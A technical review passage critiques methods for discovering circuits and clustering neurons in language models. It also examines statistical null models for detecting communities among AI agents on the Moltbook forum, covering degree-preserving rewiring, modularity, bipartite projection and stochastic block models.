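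Part of this variation comes from how edges are scored. EAP-IG, the method used in most of these experiments, moves gradually from the altered prompt to the original and weights the gradient at each step equally. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable under resampling, often more so, and no less faithful.

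Even with better scoring, the circuit found for a task still varied with how the task was phrased. In GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts for other tasks, so the effect may depend on the task and on how many sentence patterns each dataset mixes. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

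Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. They varied how common the tokens were and ran three searches for each condition. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found for one group also worked for the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use different components for two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

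Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's score depends on which edges are counted as part of it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A comparison with random circuits has to apply the same rule to the candidate and the random circuits, or the candidate may score higher because it has more edges.

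Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size. In some pairs, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score, so a sufficiency test based on that score would favour it.

### Incompatible circuits that pass the same tests

More data cannot settle the choice between circuits that fit equally well, a case of the non-identifiability described earlier. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

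The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found 535.8 consistent interpretations on average. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

All 85 perfect circuits would easily pass a comparison with random circuits. There are 10,647 ways to choose connections in this network so that every chosen neuron lies on a path from an input to the output. The perfect circuits make up less than 1 per cent of these, so each one does better than about 99 per cent of the alternatives. The test correctly identifies good circuits, but it doesn't distinguish one perfect circuit from another.

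The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since adding an edge that doesn't change the output of a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Very small networks computing simple functions may also be unusually ambiguous. Still, preferring sparse circuits did not narrow the explanations to one, and anyone who assumes that larger models are different needs to provide evidence.

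### Groups of features inside a circuit

Even a correct circuit can contain hundreds of features, too many to understand one by one. Researchers often draw the circuit as an attribution graph, which links the words of a prompt, the active features and the possible next words by their estimated influence on one another. They then merge features with similar roles into supernodes. In the graph for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one supernode might represent Texas and another might make the answer "Austin" more likely.

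Researchers have mostly formed supernodes by hand, so the result depends on who does it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group the 50 most influential features and then assign the others in batches. Unlike most clustering algorithms, the model can leave weak or isolated features ungrouped.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the process with clustering. Their features were individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and prompt, they computed an attribution profile with two parts:

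- **Input attribution:** how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, estimated as the word's embedding multiplied by the gradient of the activation.
- **Output contribution:** how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word, estimated as its activation multiplied by the gradient of that word's score.

To compare two neurons, the researchers computed one cosine similarity, a, from their input attributions and another, c, from their output contributions. They replaced negative values with zero and combined a and c using the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c). If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons are therefore similar only if they respond to the same words and have similar effects. The researchers averaged this similarity over the prompts in which both neurons appeared, then applied spectral clustering,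 choosing the number of clusters by hand.

### The silhouette score

Arora and colleagues judged the clusters partly by their silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. For each item,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is now its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, s is 0.6. A score near 1 means that the item fits its cluster well, a score near 0 puts it on a boundary, and a negative score suggests that it belongs elsewhere. The score of a clustering is the average over all items.

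In a test on questions about state capitals, spectral clustering with the harmonic mean, the chosen method, had a silhouette score of 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. K-means scored −0.06 and 0.02. Another version of spectral clustering reached 0.27 with 64 clusters, but its clusters were very unequal in size and more often mixed neurons with opposite effects. The researchers preferred the harmonic mean because it gave balanced clusters and almost never mixed opposite effects, though the method partly ensures this separation by giving neurons with opposite effects a similarity of zero.

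No fixed silhouette score indicates real clusters. If we spread points evenly along a line and cut it in half, the average score is about 0.63, even though there is no gap between the halves. Scores are often much lower in data with many dimensions, so 0.19 could be high or low for these neurons. Scores from a single continuous cloud, like the one proposed for the lobes in Gemma, would provide a baseline.

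### Whether the supernodes do what their labels suggest

The more convincing evidence in *ADAG* comes from switching clusters off. For the question about Dallas, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7 per cent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent. Switching off any of the other 23 clusters listed for this prompt left "Austin" at 87.9 per cent or more.

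Those 23 clusters are a useful informal control because they show that disabling a cluster in the circuit does not always change the answer. However, they do not match the two important clusters in size or influence, and many concern other states.

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They divided the neurons into 20 clusters and, for each cluster, generated 50 answers with it switched off and 50 with its activations doubled. Normally, 28 per cent of answers were harmful. Switching off a 13-neuron cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling a cluster that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. The standard errors were about 5 or 6 percentage points, so these increases are too large to be explained by picking the largest effects from 40 trials.

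The labels were less reliable than these two results suggest. Switching off a cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful answers to zero, and doubling it raised them to 38 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect from the label. Some interventions also disrupted the model more generally. For example, switching off the "pills safety redirect" cluster raised incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent.

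The main experiments compare several clustering algorithms with each other, but do not compare the clusters with random groups of neurons. They therefore show that some clusters strongly affect the answer, but not that grouping the neurons this way matters. A suitable null model would shuffle the cluster labels among neurons in the same layer with similar influence. This would keep the circuit's neurons and the group sizes the same, and change only which neurons are grouped together.

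*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes two controls of this kind for supernodes. The first draws random features from outside all the supernodes for the relevant concepts, matching the number of features in each layer. These features may matter less to the answer, so the second selects the most influential features in the graph, regardless of supernode, until their total influence matches. The first control uses only three random draws per intervention, so a single intervention's p-value can't be below 1/4, and a significant result requires combining many interventions.

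## Communities among AI agents tested by rewiring their replies

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit. Its users are AI agents, which post in topic forums called submolts and reply to each other in threads. Researchers can download the public record, and within weeks of the opening several teams were searching it for communities of agents.

Agents typically join Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. The agent checks the feed, may comment on a post and may write one of its own.

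Nobody knows how many Moltbook accounts are independent agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post under any agent's name. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that treating all the activity as autonomous may overstate what the agents did by themselves. A network of replies records what the accounts did, whether a program or a person wrote the replies.

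### Swapping the ends of replies

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, downloaded every available post on 2 February, about five days after Moltbook launched. They drew a link from each commenter to the agent whose post or comment it answered, which gave 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links. To find communities, they ignored the direction of the links and used a greedy algorithm, which starts with every agent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger gives the highest modularity. Because the algorithm never undoes a merge, it can miss better divisions.

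The null model was degree-preserving rewiring. Suppose agent A replies to B in a philosophy forum and C replies to D in a trading forum. A swap makes A reply to D and C reply to B. Each agent still replies to, and receives replies from, the same number of agents as before. If either new link already exists, the program skips the swap.

After many swaps, every agent still replies to as many others as before and receives replies from as many. Everything else about the arrangement becomes random, including mutual replies, triangles and communities. The swaps also ignore forums and dates, so in the example C now replies to a philosophy post that it may never have seen.

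If A and B belong to one community and C and D to another, a swap turns two links inside communities into two links between them. The degrees stay the same, so the share of links expected inside communities by chance doesn't change, and the modularity of this division falls by 2/L, where L is the number of linked pairs. L is about 150,000 here if about 13 per cent of the links are mutual, as Li and colleagues found two days later.

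Hou and Ji show their values only in charts and state only the direction of each difference in the text. Three other studies of Moltbook's early weeks give an idea of the sizes involved. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers 5,981 agents, Li and colleagues studied 22,021, and *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2026) covers 39,557.

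| Property | Meaning | Hou and Ji's network compared with rewired ones | Values in the other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Share of links inside communities, minus the share expected from degrees | Higher | 0.303 |
| Clustering | How often two neighbours of an agent are linked to each other | Higher | 0.330 to 0.542 (averaged over agents) |
| Degree assortativity | Correlation between the degrees of linked agents | More negative | −0.185 to −0.210 |
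| Inequality of community sizes | Gini index, which is 0 when all communities are equal in size | Lower | Not reported |
| Largest connected part | Share of agents that belong to it | About the same | Not reported |

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports a modularity of 0.303 for a network where agents have about 21 neighbours on average. A formula derived by Guimerà and his colleagues gives a modularity of about 0.20 for a random graph with the same number of nodes and links. Chance alone could therefore account for roughly two thirds of the 0.303. This estimate is rough because Moltbook has hubs, which a random graph lacks. Rewired versions of the Moltbook network would give a better estimate.

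### How many swaps are enough

Hou and Ji do not say how many null networks they generated or how many swaps they made for each. Without the number of networks, readers cannot tell how small a p-value the test could have produced. The number of swaps matters even more, because a network is almost a copy of the original after only a few swaps.

They used the R version of igraph, a package for network analysis. The manual page for its rewiring function, *keeping_degseq* by Nepusz and Csardi, gives a default of 100 trials. These would move at most 200 of the 161,320 links, or 0.12 per cent.

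A test against such near-copies could still give a high z-score. Suppose 45 per cent of the links lie inside communities and 15 per cent would by chance. Moving 200 links, in 100 swaps, then reduces the number inside communities by about 60, with a standard deviation of about 9. The modularity of the original division falls by a negligible 0.0004 (60/150,000), yet the real network is about 7 standard deviations above its copies, because 100 swaps have nearly the same effect every time.

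Hou and Ji describe their difference in modularity as substantial, so they probably made far more than 100 swaps. After T successful swaps, the share of links that no swap has touched is about

e^(−2T/161,320).

An example in the R manual makes ten trials per node. Here, that would be 174,170 trials, which would leave about 12 per cent of the original links in place even if every trial succeeded. Igraph's Python version defaults to ten trials per link, or about 1.6 million here, which would leave almost none. Many trials fail around hubs because the new link often exists already. According to *Sampling graphs with a given degree sequence*, a post on igraph's forum, enough rewiring gives every network with the same degrees an effectively equal chance of being produced. To check that they have done enough, researchers can record modularity during the swaps and continue well after it stops falling.

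### More clustering but fewer triangles

Two of Hou and Ji's results seem to contradict each other. Clustering was higher than in the rewired networks, but closed triads, in which all three agents are linked, were rarer. They define clustering as

C = 3 × number of triangles / number of connected triples,

where a connected triple is an agent together with two of its neighbours. An agent with k neighbours is at the centre of k(k − 1)/2 connected triples. Rewiring preserves degrees, so it should leave the bottom of the fraction nearly unchanged, and a higher C should mean more triangles.

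Sets of three agents with no links between them (empty triads) were also more common than in the rewired networks. With fixed degrees, this too implies fewer triangles, because each extra triangle reduces the number of empty triads by exactly one. Mutual replies complicate the count slightly because they put two directed links between the same pair. They are unlikely to resolve the contradiction, because triads with mutual replies were also under-represented. When fewer links are mutual, more pairs are linked, which usually leaves fewer empty triads.

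The reported clustering may be a different measure from the one in the formula. Researchers often calculate the share of each agent's pairs of neighbours that are linked, then average it over all agents. Suppose a hub is linked to 1,000 agents, who form 500 linked pairs. Each of the 1,000 agents has two neighbours who are linked to each other, so the average is almost 1. But the hub is at the centre of 499,500 connected triples, so C is about 0.003. Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast on Moltbook, with an average of 0.330 and a C of 0.0084. Hou and Ji report that Moltbook's clustering exceeded that of nearly all the human networks they compared it with, which is more consistent with the average than with C.

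The other likely cause is sampling. To save computing time, Hou and Ji counted triads among 5,000 randomly chosen agents and the links between them. This keeps 29 per cent of the agents but only about 8 per cent of the links and 2.4 per cent of the triads. The result can depend heavily on whether the sample includes the largest hub. In the network that Li and colleagues studied, one agent had 16,879 links, which put it at the centre of about 142 million connected triples. The other 22,020 agents would together be at the centre of fewer than 4 million if each had the average 19 links.

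A random sample of 5,000 agents leaves out any given agent 71 per cent of the time. If the same sample was used for the real and rewired networks and the largest hub was missing, connected triads would probably look too rare in the real network. Less active agents on Moltbook link mainly to hubs, as the negative assortativity shows, so removing a hub removes many of their links. Rewiring spreads those links over more agents, so more of the links remain in the sample. Repeating the count with many samples would show whether the result depends on which agents are sampled.

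Hubs also explain why a comparison with a plain random graph is too easy to pass. Li and colleagues report that Moltbook's average clustering of 0.542 was 670 times that of an equivalent random graph. But the network's largest hub was linked to as many as 77 per cent of all agents. If an agent has five neighbours, including this hub, and the hub is linked to 77 per cent of the other four, the agent's clustering is 0.31 even if those four have no links to each other. Rewiring preserves such hubs, which a plain random graph lacks.

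### Groups without preferences

If Hou and Ji's finding on modularity holds up, something besides the agents' degrees produced the communities. Agents may prefer certain partners, or the communities may reflect which posts each agent sees, since agents can reply only to those.

A schedule alone can create communities. Suppose 200 agents each reply to ten others at random, but 100 agents are active only in the morning and the other 100 only in the evening. Every link then falls within a single shift, so dividing the agents by shift gives a modularity of 1 − 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Rewired versions of the network would reach only about 0.2, so the test would reject the null model even though no agent prefers some partners over others.

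Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median time to a first comment on Moltbook was 55 seconds and that 91.4 per cent of post authors never returned to their own threads. Zhu and colleagues found that a typical Moltbook post gained half of its links within three minutes, compared with nearly two hours on Reddit. Which agents reply to each other may therefore depend largely on which posts were new when their programs activated them.

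Shared ownership is another possible cause. If one person runs 88 agents on one computer, the agents may become active at the same time, follow the same instructions and comment on each other's posts. The accounts would form a real community, but it would reflect one owner's settings. Hou and Ji similarly note that some of their results may come from the prompts and rules that humans chose.

Forums also separate agents, though less than one might expect. Li and colleagues found that 70.2 per cent of the posts they analysed were in one forum, "general", and the rest were spread across about 2,400 others.

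### Shuffling within forums and hours

To test for agents' preferences, a researcher can restrict which replies may swap recipients. The null model then keeps the agents' opportunities to reply and randomises their choices among them.

| Replies that may trade recipients | What the shuffle also keeps | Groups that would still stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | Nothing beyond each agent's activity and popularity | Groups from any cause, including forums and schedules |
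| Two in the same forum | How much each agent writes and receives in each forum | Groups that the choice of forum does not explain |
| Two in the same half-hour | How much each agent writes and receives at each time | Groups that schedules do not explain |
| Two in the same forum and half-hour | Both of these | Groups among agents who were in the same place at the same time |
| Two in the same thread | Almost the entire network | Almost none |

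The rewiring in the last row preserves too much of the original network because agents rarely reply to each other's comments. Li and colleagues counted 496,921 comments but only 19,580 replies to comments, so nearly all links lead to the post's author. If agents A and C both comment on B's post, swapping their recipients changes nothing because both recipients are B.

The length of the time window also needs care. Half an hour is a sensible starting point because it matches OpenClaw's default schedule. A day-long window would mix morning and evening agents, so the groups from the earlier example would again appear significant. With a window of a few seconds, hardly any replies would have another reply to swap with. Trying several windows shows the timescale at which the communities disappear, provided the researcher reports every window tried.

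Shuffling individual replies can also exaggerate the evidence for communities. An agent that replied 30 times to one partner may end up with 30 partners. The shuffled network then has more links than the real one, and denser networks have lower modularity by chance. Part of the difference in modularity would therefore come from repeated replies to the same agent, which may reflect a preference but do not require a community. Counting each pair of agents only once before shuffling avoids this problem but ignores how often they interact.

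Arthur's maximum-entropy null models offer a way to combine such constraints. The idea is to choose the link probabilities that are as random as possible while matching selected properties of the data on average. In the gravity model, which Arthur uses for networks in space, the probability of a link between nodes i and j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = λᵢ + λⱼ + μ,

where λᵢ and λⱼ depend on the two nodes and μ depends on how far apart they are. A computer adjusts these values until the expected degree of every node, and the expected number of links at each distance, equal the observed ones. For Moltbook, the distances could be replaced by categories such as "same main forum and similar hours" or "same main forum but different hours".

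One of Arthur's experiments used artificial networks with two groups of 30 nodes, where the probability of a link was 0.5 inside a group and 0.025 between groups. When each group occupied its own small area, the test found nothing significant, because distance already explained the division. When the two areas overlapped, the test found the same groups significant. Likewise, if each Moltbook community had its own forum and hours, this null model would explain the communities, but that wouldn't mean they don't exist.

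Matching the data only on average also suits incomplete records. The crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues missed some nested comments because Moltbook's interface does not return long threads in full, so the observed degrees are approximate. The main obstacle is computing time, because Arthur's method considers every pair of nodes. It is practical for networks of hundreds or perhaps a thousand nodes, but Hou and Ji's network has about 152 million pairs.

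### Why algorithms disagree

Li and colleagues searched their network for communities with two algorithms. Label propagation, in which each agent repeatedly adopts the label most common among its neighbours, produced 18 communities. The other algorithm, which maximises modularity, produced 109; the paper describes it as a greedy algorithm in the results section but names Louvain in the methods section.

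They interpret the two counts as broad communities containing more specialised ones. They may be right, but the counts alone cannot show it. If they are, nearly every community among the 109 would lie inside one of the 18, which would be easy to check. The adjusted Rand score would measure how far the two divisions agree beyond chance. Running both algorithms on rewired networks would also help, because the algorithms might return very different counts there too.

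Modularity has its own preferences about size. Merging two communities changes it by

l/L − d₁d₂/(2L²),

where l is the number of links between them and d₁ and d₂ are the sums of their members' degrees. The merger therefore raises modularity whenever d₁d₂ is less than 2Ll. Consider two groups of 20 agents in which everyone is linked to everyone else in the group, with only one link between the groups. The degrees in each add up to 381. In a network with 150,000 linked pairs, d₁d₂ is about 145,000 and 2Ll is 300,000, so the best division merges the two groups. Network scientists call this the resolution limit. It gets worse as the network grows, because L increases while the groups stay the same.

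Hubs cause the opposite problem. In modularity, the number of links expected by chance between two agents with degrees kᵢ and kⱼ is kᵢkⱼ/2L. Arthur notes that this holds only if no node has a degree above the square root of the number of nodes, which is about 148 for the network that Li and colleagues studied. Its largest hub had 16,879 links, and another prominent agent had 3,612. The formula predicts about 145 links between these two, but they can have at most one in each direction. Modularity therefore strongly favours putting them in different communities, even if they reply to each other.

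Neither problem invalidates a comparison with rewired networks, because the same formula applies to those networks too. The list of communities is less reliable, because many different ways of dividing the network may have almost the same modularity, as in the weakly clustered networks that Rubinov and Sporns studied.

Moltbook may be better described as a core and periphery than as a set of communities. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that 0.9 per cent of 39,924 accounts formed a core and the rest formed a sparsely connected periphery. In an ideal core-periphery network, as Ansari and Pawanesh define it, all core nodes are linked to each other, and peripheral nodes are linked only to the core. An algorithm that looks only for communities cannot return this pattern, and might instead divide the periphery according to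 which hub each agent replied to. The two structures can also coexist, with a core inside each community or one core that spans several.

### Fitting a model instead of rejecting one

The stochastic block model can represent both communities and a core. It assumes that each agent belongs to a group and that the groups determine how likely two agents are to be linked. The degree-corrected version also allows for differences in activity, with the expected number of links between agents i and j equal to

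θᵢ θⱼ ω(gᵢ, gⱼ).

Here θ is an agent's general tendency to have links, and ω is the rate of links between the two agents' groups. If ω is high within groups and low between them, the groups are communities. If ω is high within one group, moderate between that group and a second, and low within the second, the first group is a core and the second is its periphery.

The usual fitting method searches for the division that gives the shortest description of the network. The description specifies the groups and their rates, and the links given those groups. Adding groups shortens the description of the links but lengthens the description of the groups. In a random network, extra groups usually add more length than they save, so the method can return a single group without a separate null model.

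The physicist Tiago Peixoto has argued for this approach, which he calls inferential because it involves inferring what process could have generated the network. He contrasts it with descriptive methods such as maximising modularity, which find groups that fit a definition. In one of his examples, a random network of 30 nodes contains a small set whose members are all linked to each other. Maximising modularity also divides the remaining nodes into groups, although their links are random. According to Arthur, Peixoto also argues that hypothesis tests for communities always give significant results and offer little insight. This objection is a strong one for Moltbook, since few people would expect agents on a forum to reply to each other completely at random.

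Arthur replies that a test is informative if it addresses a specific question and uses a demanding null model. On Peixoto's example, a version of Arthur's test that can leave nodes unassigned picks out only the tightly linked set. It also finds no significance when the null model already explains the groups, as in the spatial experiment. Arthur does agree that researchers should avoid standard modularity maximisation when good alternatives exist.

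The two approaches gave different answers for a well-known network of friendships in a karate club that later split in two. The block model's best description had no communities. When Arthur forced it to use two groups, it gave similar scores to a division into the two factions and a division into leaders and followers. In Arthur's own test, he compared the network with 1,000 random ones in which each member had the same number of friendships on average, and none split as strongly into two communities.

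These answers are compatible because the split can be stronger than the nodes' degrees alone would produce and still, in such a small network, shorten the network's description by less than the length needed to describe the groups. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the researcher wants to test for the known conflict or find the best summary of the network.

In a second example, the block model that best described a network of political blogs had 19 groups. Arthur then generated a random network that kept only the two broadest patterns in the data, and the block model divided it into 15 groups, which Arthur considers most likely spurious. If agents or blogs vary continuously, the number of blocks is weak evidence of how many separate groups there are, even if the blocks approximate real structure in the network.

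### Comparisons with Reddit

A human platform can serve as a baseline, but it is not a null model. Zhu and colleagues compared Moltbook with a week of activity on Reddit and interpreted Moltbook's higher clustering and density as signs of a more tightly bound community. Moltbook's density was about 550 times Reddit's, mostly because Reddit's network had about 200 times as many accounts. The average number of neighbours differed much less, at 17.6 on Moltbook and 6.4 on Reddit. Comparing each platform with its own rewired networks would separate the effect of how replies are arranged from the effects of size and activity.

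Reciprocity is easier to interpret than modularity. Zhu and colleagues found that 13.6 per cent of links on Moltbook were mutual, compared with 31.0 per cent on Reddit. If communities are supposed to be groups of agents who converse with each other, the low share of mutual links is evidence against them on Moltbook, regardless of modularity.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, extended the comparison to Moltbook's first six months, using six months of early Reddit from 2008. A pattern they describe as broadcasting, in which an agent comments on two others who have no other contact with it or each other, was much more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. This may be due to a few extremely active accounts, because an agent that comments on 10,000 others can produce about 50 million instances of the pattern by itself, and Sodano and colleagues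 found one account with over 120,000 comments. Hou and Ji's rewired networks, which included equally active agents, had more instances of the pattern than the real network, though that result came from the sample of 5,000.

The same study also tested groups against information not used to find them. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped forums that shared more commenters than expected by chance, then measured how similar the post titles were within each group. On Moltbook, the average similarity was 0.426, compared with 0.347 when they shuffled the content among the forums. On Reddit, it was 0.609, compared with 0.344. The p-value for Moltbook was 0.003, so its groups are related to content, but the increase over shuffled content was less than a third as large as on Reddit.

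Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 per cent of Moltbook's forums contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. When forums differ so little in topic, even a correct grouping would match their content only weakly, so a weak match does not show that the groups are false.

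## Groups of agents inferred from shared forums

Researchers can also build a network of agents by linking any two that have posted in the same forum, even if they never replied to each other. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) did this for Moltbook's first twelve days in *Let There Be Claws*. They started with a table of which agents posted in which forums and turned it into a network of agents, a step called bipartite projection.

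The table has 10,191 agents, 759 forums and 12,039 agent-forum links. It is very sparse, because 88.3 per cent of the agents posted in only one forum and 68.6 per cent of the forums had only one posting agent. The projection, which links agents that posted in the same forum, is dense. It has about 32 million links, or 62 per cent of all possible pairs, and nearly all of these links come from one forum, m/general. A forum with 8,000 posting agents would produce 31,996,000 links, so m/general probably had slightly fewer than 8,000.

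### Three ways to weight a shared forum

Sharing a forum with four other agents suggests a closer connection than sharing one with thousands, so Price and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the link between two agents. Each method adds up a contribution from every forum the two agents share. The table shows the contribution of a forum with k posting agents under each method.

| Scheme | Weight for each pair | Total weight from a forum of 5 | Total weight from a forum of 5,000 |
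|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap count | 1 | 10 | 12,497,500 |
| Degree-normalised | 1/(k − 1) | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| Pair-normalised | 2/(k(k − 1)) | 1 | 1 |

The choice of weighting can determine the result. Suppose 10,000 agents each post in a single forum, with 8,000 of them in one large forum and the rest in 200 forums of ten. No links run between forums, so the modularity of a division by forum is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each forum's share of the total weight. This modularity is 0.0006 with the overlap count, 0.36 with degree-normalised weights and 0.995 with pair-normalised weights.

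Price and colleagues chose degree-normalised weights as a compromise. With these weights, an agent in a forum of k agents has k − 1 links of weight 1/(k − 1), so each shared forum adds exactly 1 to its strength. An agent's strength is therefore the number of forums it shares with at least one other agent.

### Three modularities from one table

Price and colleagues searched several parts of the network for communities:

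| Part of the network | Resolution setting | Communities | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 agents with the highest strength, without the weaker half of their links | 1 | 5 | 0.39 |
| The strongest tenth of all links, joining 9,999 agents | 2 | 79 | 0.653 |
| Only forums with at most 100 posting agents, leaving 804 agents | 1 | 99 | 0.90 |

The three values measure different things. The first row covers the agents that posted in the most forums, because strength is a count of forums. The third row excludes m/general, which removes most of the agents.

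The second row also uses a different formula. At a resolution setting of γ, modularity becomes

Q = Σ [ l/L − γ(d/2L)² ],

so a setting of 2 subtracts twice the share of links expected by chance. Ten separate communities of equal size score 0.90 at a setting of 1 and 0.80 at a setting of 2. Price and colleagues raised the setting because the default gave a few very large communities dominated by m/general. Even so, the largest of their 79 communities has 7,291 agents, while the median has four.

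Keeping only the strongest tenth of the links also means that part of the filtered network apparently depends on how the program ordered ties. Only 1,191 agents posted in more than one forum, so probably more than 6,000 posted only in m/general. Those agents are joined by at least 18 million links, all with exactly the same weight. The filter kept only 3.2 million links in total but cut off just 192 agents, so it must have kept some of these equal links and dropped others.

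Price and colleagues warn that their crawl may have missed posts from busy periods and favoured early or English-speaking accounts, and that more complete data could change the communities. They recommend trying a range of resolution settings, and they make no claims about who ran the accounts or why. But they do not compare any modularity with its value under a null model, in either the main text or the appendices. In the appendix on weighting, they compare the three schemes only with each other.

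### How projection creates communities

A small example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose 80 agents each post in one of ten forums, eight to a forum. Projection links every agent to the other seven in its forum, which gives ten separate cliques, or groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Each clique has 28 of the 280 links and a tenth of the total degree. The modularity is

Q = 10 × (28/280 − 0.1²) = 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90.

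The agents did nothing except choose a forum. They may never have read each other's posts.

Degree-preserving rewiring of the projected network would make these communities look highly significant. The rewired networks would also have 80 agents with seven links each, but the links would no longer form cliques. Their modularity would be about 0.34, according to the formula of Guimerà and his colleagues for random graphs. The test would correctly reject the claim that the links are random given the agents' degrees, but that claim was never plausible, because a forum always links all its members to one another.

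The 804 agents in Moltbook's smaller forums would probably give the same result. They have 3,368 links, and a random graph of that size has a modularity of about 0.36, far below the observed 0.90.

Projection distorts other statistics too. In the co-posting network, 99.1 per cent of connected triples are closed, meaning that all three agents are linked. The figure is 2.6 per cent in a comment network that Price and colleagues built from the same platform. Agents in the co-posting network also tend to be linked to agents of similar degree (a correlation of 0.81), whereas the correlation in the comment network is slightly negative. Cliques would produce both differences, since everyone in a clique has the same neighbours.

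The same effect appears when the shared item is an event instead of a forum. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) defined a coordination episode on Moltbook as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes, and linked every pair of agents in each episode. An episode with nine agents, about the average for posts, adds as many as 36 links and 84 triangles. The network's high clustering, 0.61, is therefore weak evidence of tightly knit groups. Five agents may also comment within ten minutes without coordinating, since the first comment on the platform typically arrives within a minute.

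*Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks* (Arthur, 2019) proposes a version of modularity whose expected values come from rewiring the original table and then projecting it. This baseline is better, but the ten cliques still score 0.90. In Arthur's simulations, though, algorithms recovered planted communities about as well from the projection as from the full table when agents and groups had fairly even numbers of links.

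### Shuffling the table before projecting it

A suitable null model randomises the agent-forum table while preserving how many forums each agent posts in and how many agents post in each forum. The researcher then projects the randomised table into a network of agents linked by shared forums. One way to randomise the table is to swap single forums between two agents, much as Hou and Ji swapped the recipients of two replies. The Curveball algorithm is faster because it takes two agents at a time, pools all the forums that only one of them posts in, and randomly redistributes those forums between them.

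When a swap fails because an agent already posts in the forum it would move to, the program must still count the attempt as a step. If it counts only successful swaps, it spends too little time on tables that allow few swaps. Shao found and corrected this mistake in an earlier program in *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026). In a small network of tourists and sights, the correction changed z-scores by at most 0.27, less than the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

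In the example of ten forums, every shuffled table still has eight agents in each forum. Shuffling changes which agents share a forum, but the projection always consists of ten cliques and has a modularity of 0.90. The forum sizes alone produce this community structure, so every null network has the same modularity as the real one and the p-value is 1.

To test Moltbook's communities this way, a researcher would repeat the whole analysis on each shuffled table, with the same weights, filters, algorithm and resolution setting.

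About 9,000 agents posted in only one forum, and shuffling them between forums barely changes the network's structure, so most of the information must come from the other 1,191 agents, who account for about 3,000 agent-forum links. If agents who post in one cryptocurrency forum often post in another, the real network may differ clearly from the shuffled ones. That difference would be evidence that agents choose related forums, but not that they work together.

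Some statistics cannot be tested this way. Shao explains that the forum sizes alone determine the total number of co-posting pairs, when each pair is counted once for every forum the two agents share. In the ten-forum example, the total is always 280, so its standard deviation under the null model is zero and a z-score would be undefined.

The bipartite configuration model is an alternative that preserves the numbers only on average. Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, used it to decide which pairs to link. The model treats every entry in the table as an independent event. The probability that agent a posts in forum s is

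p = xₐyₛ / (1 + xₐyₛ),

where a computer fits x for each agent and y for each forum in the same way as the values in Arthur's gravity model. The probability that two agents share a given forum is the product of their two probabilities. From these products, the researcher can calculate how likely a pair is to share at least as many forums as it does, without generating any random tables.

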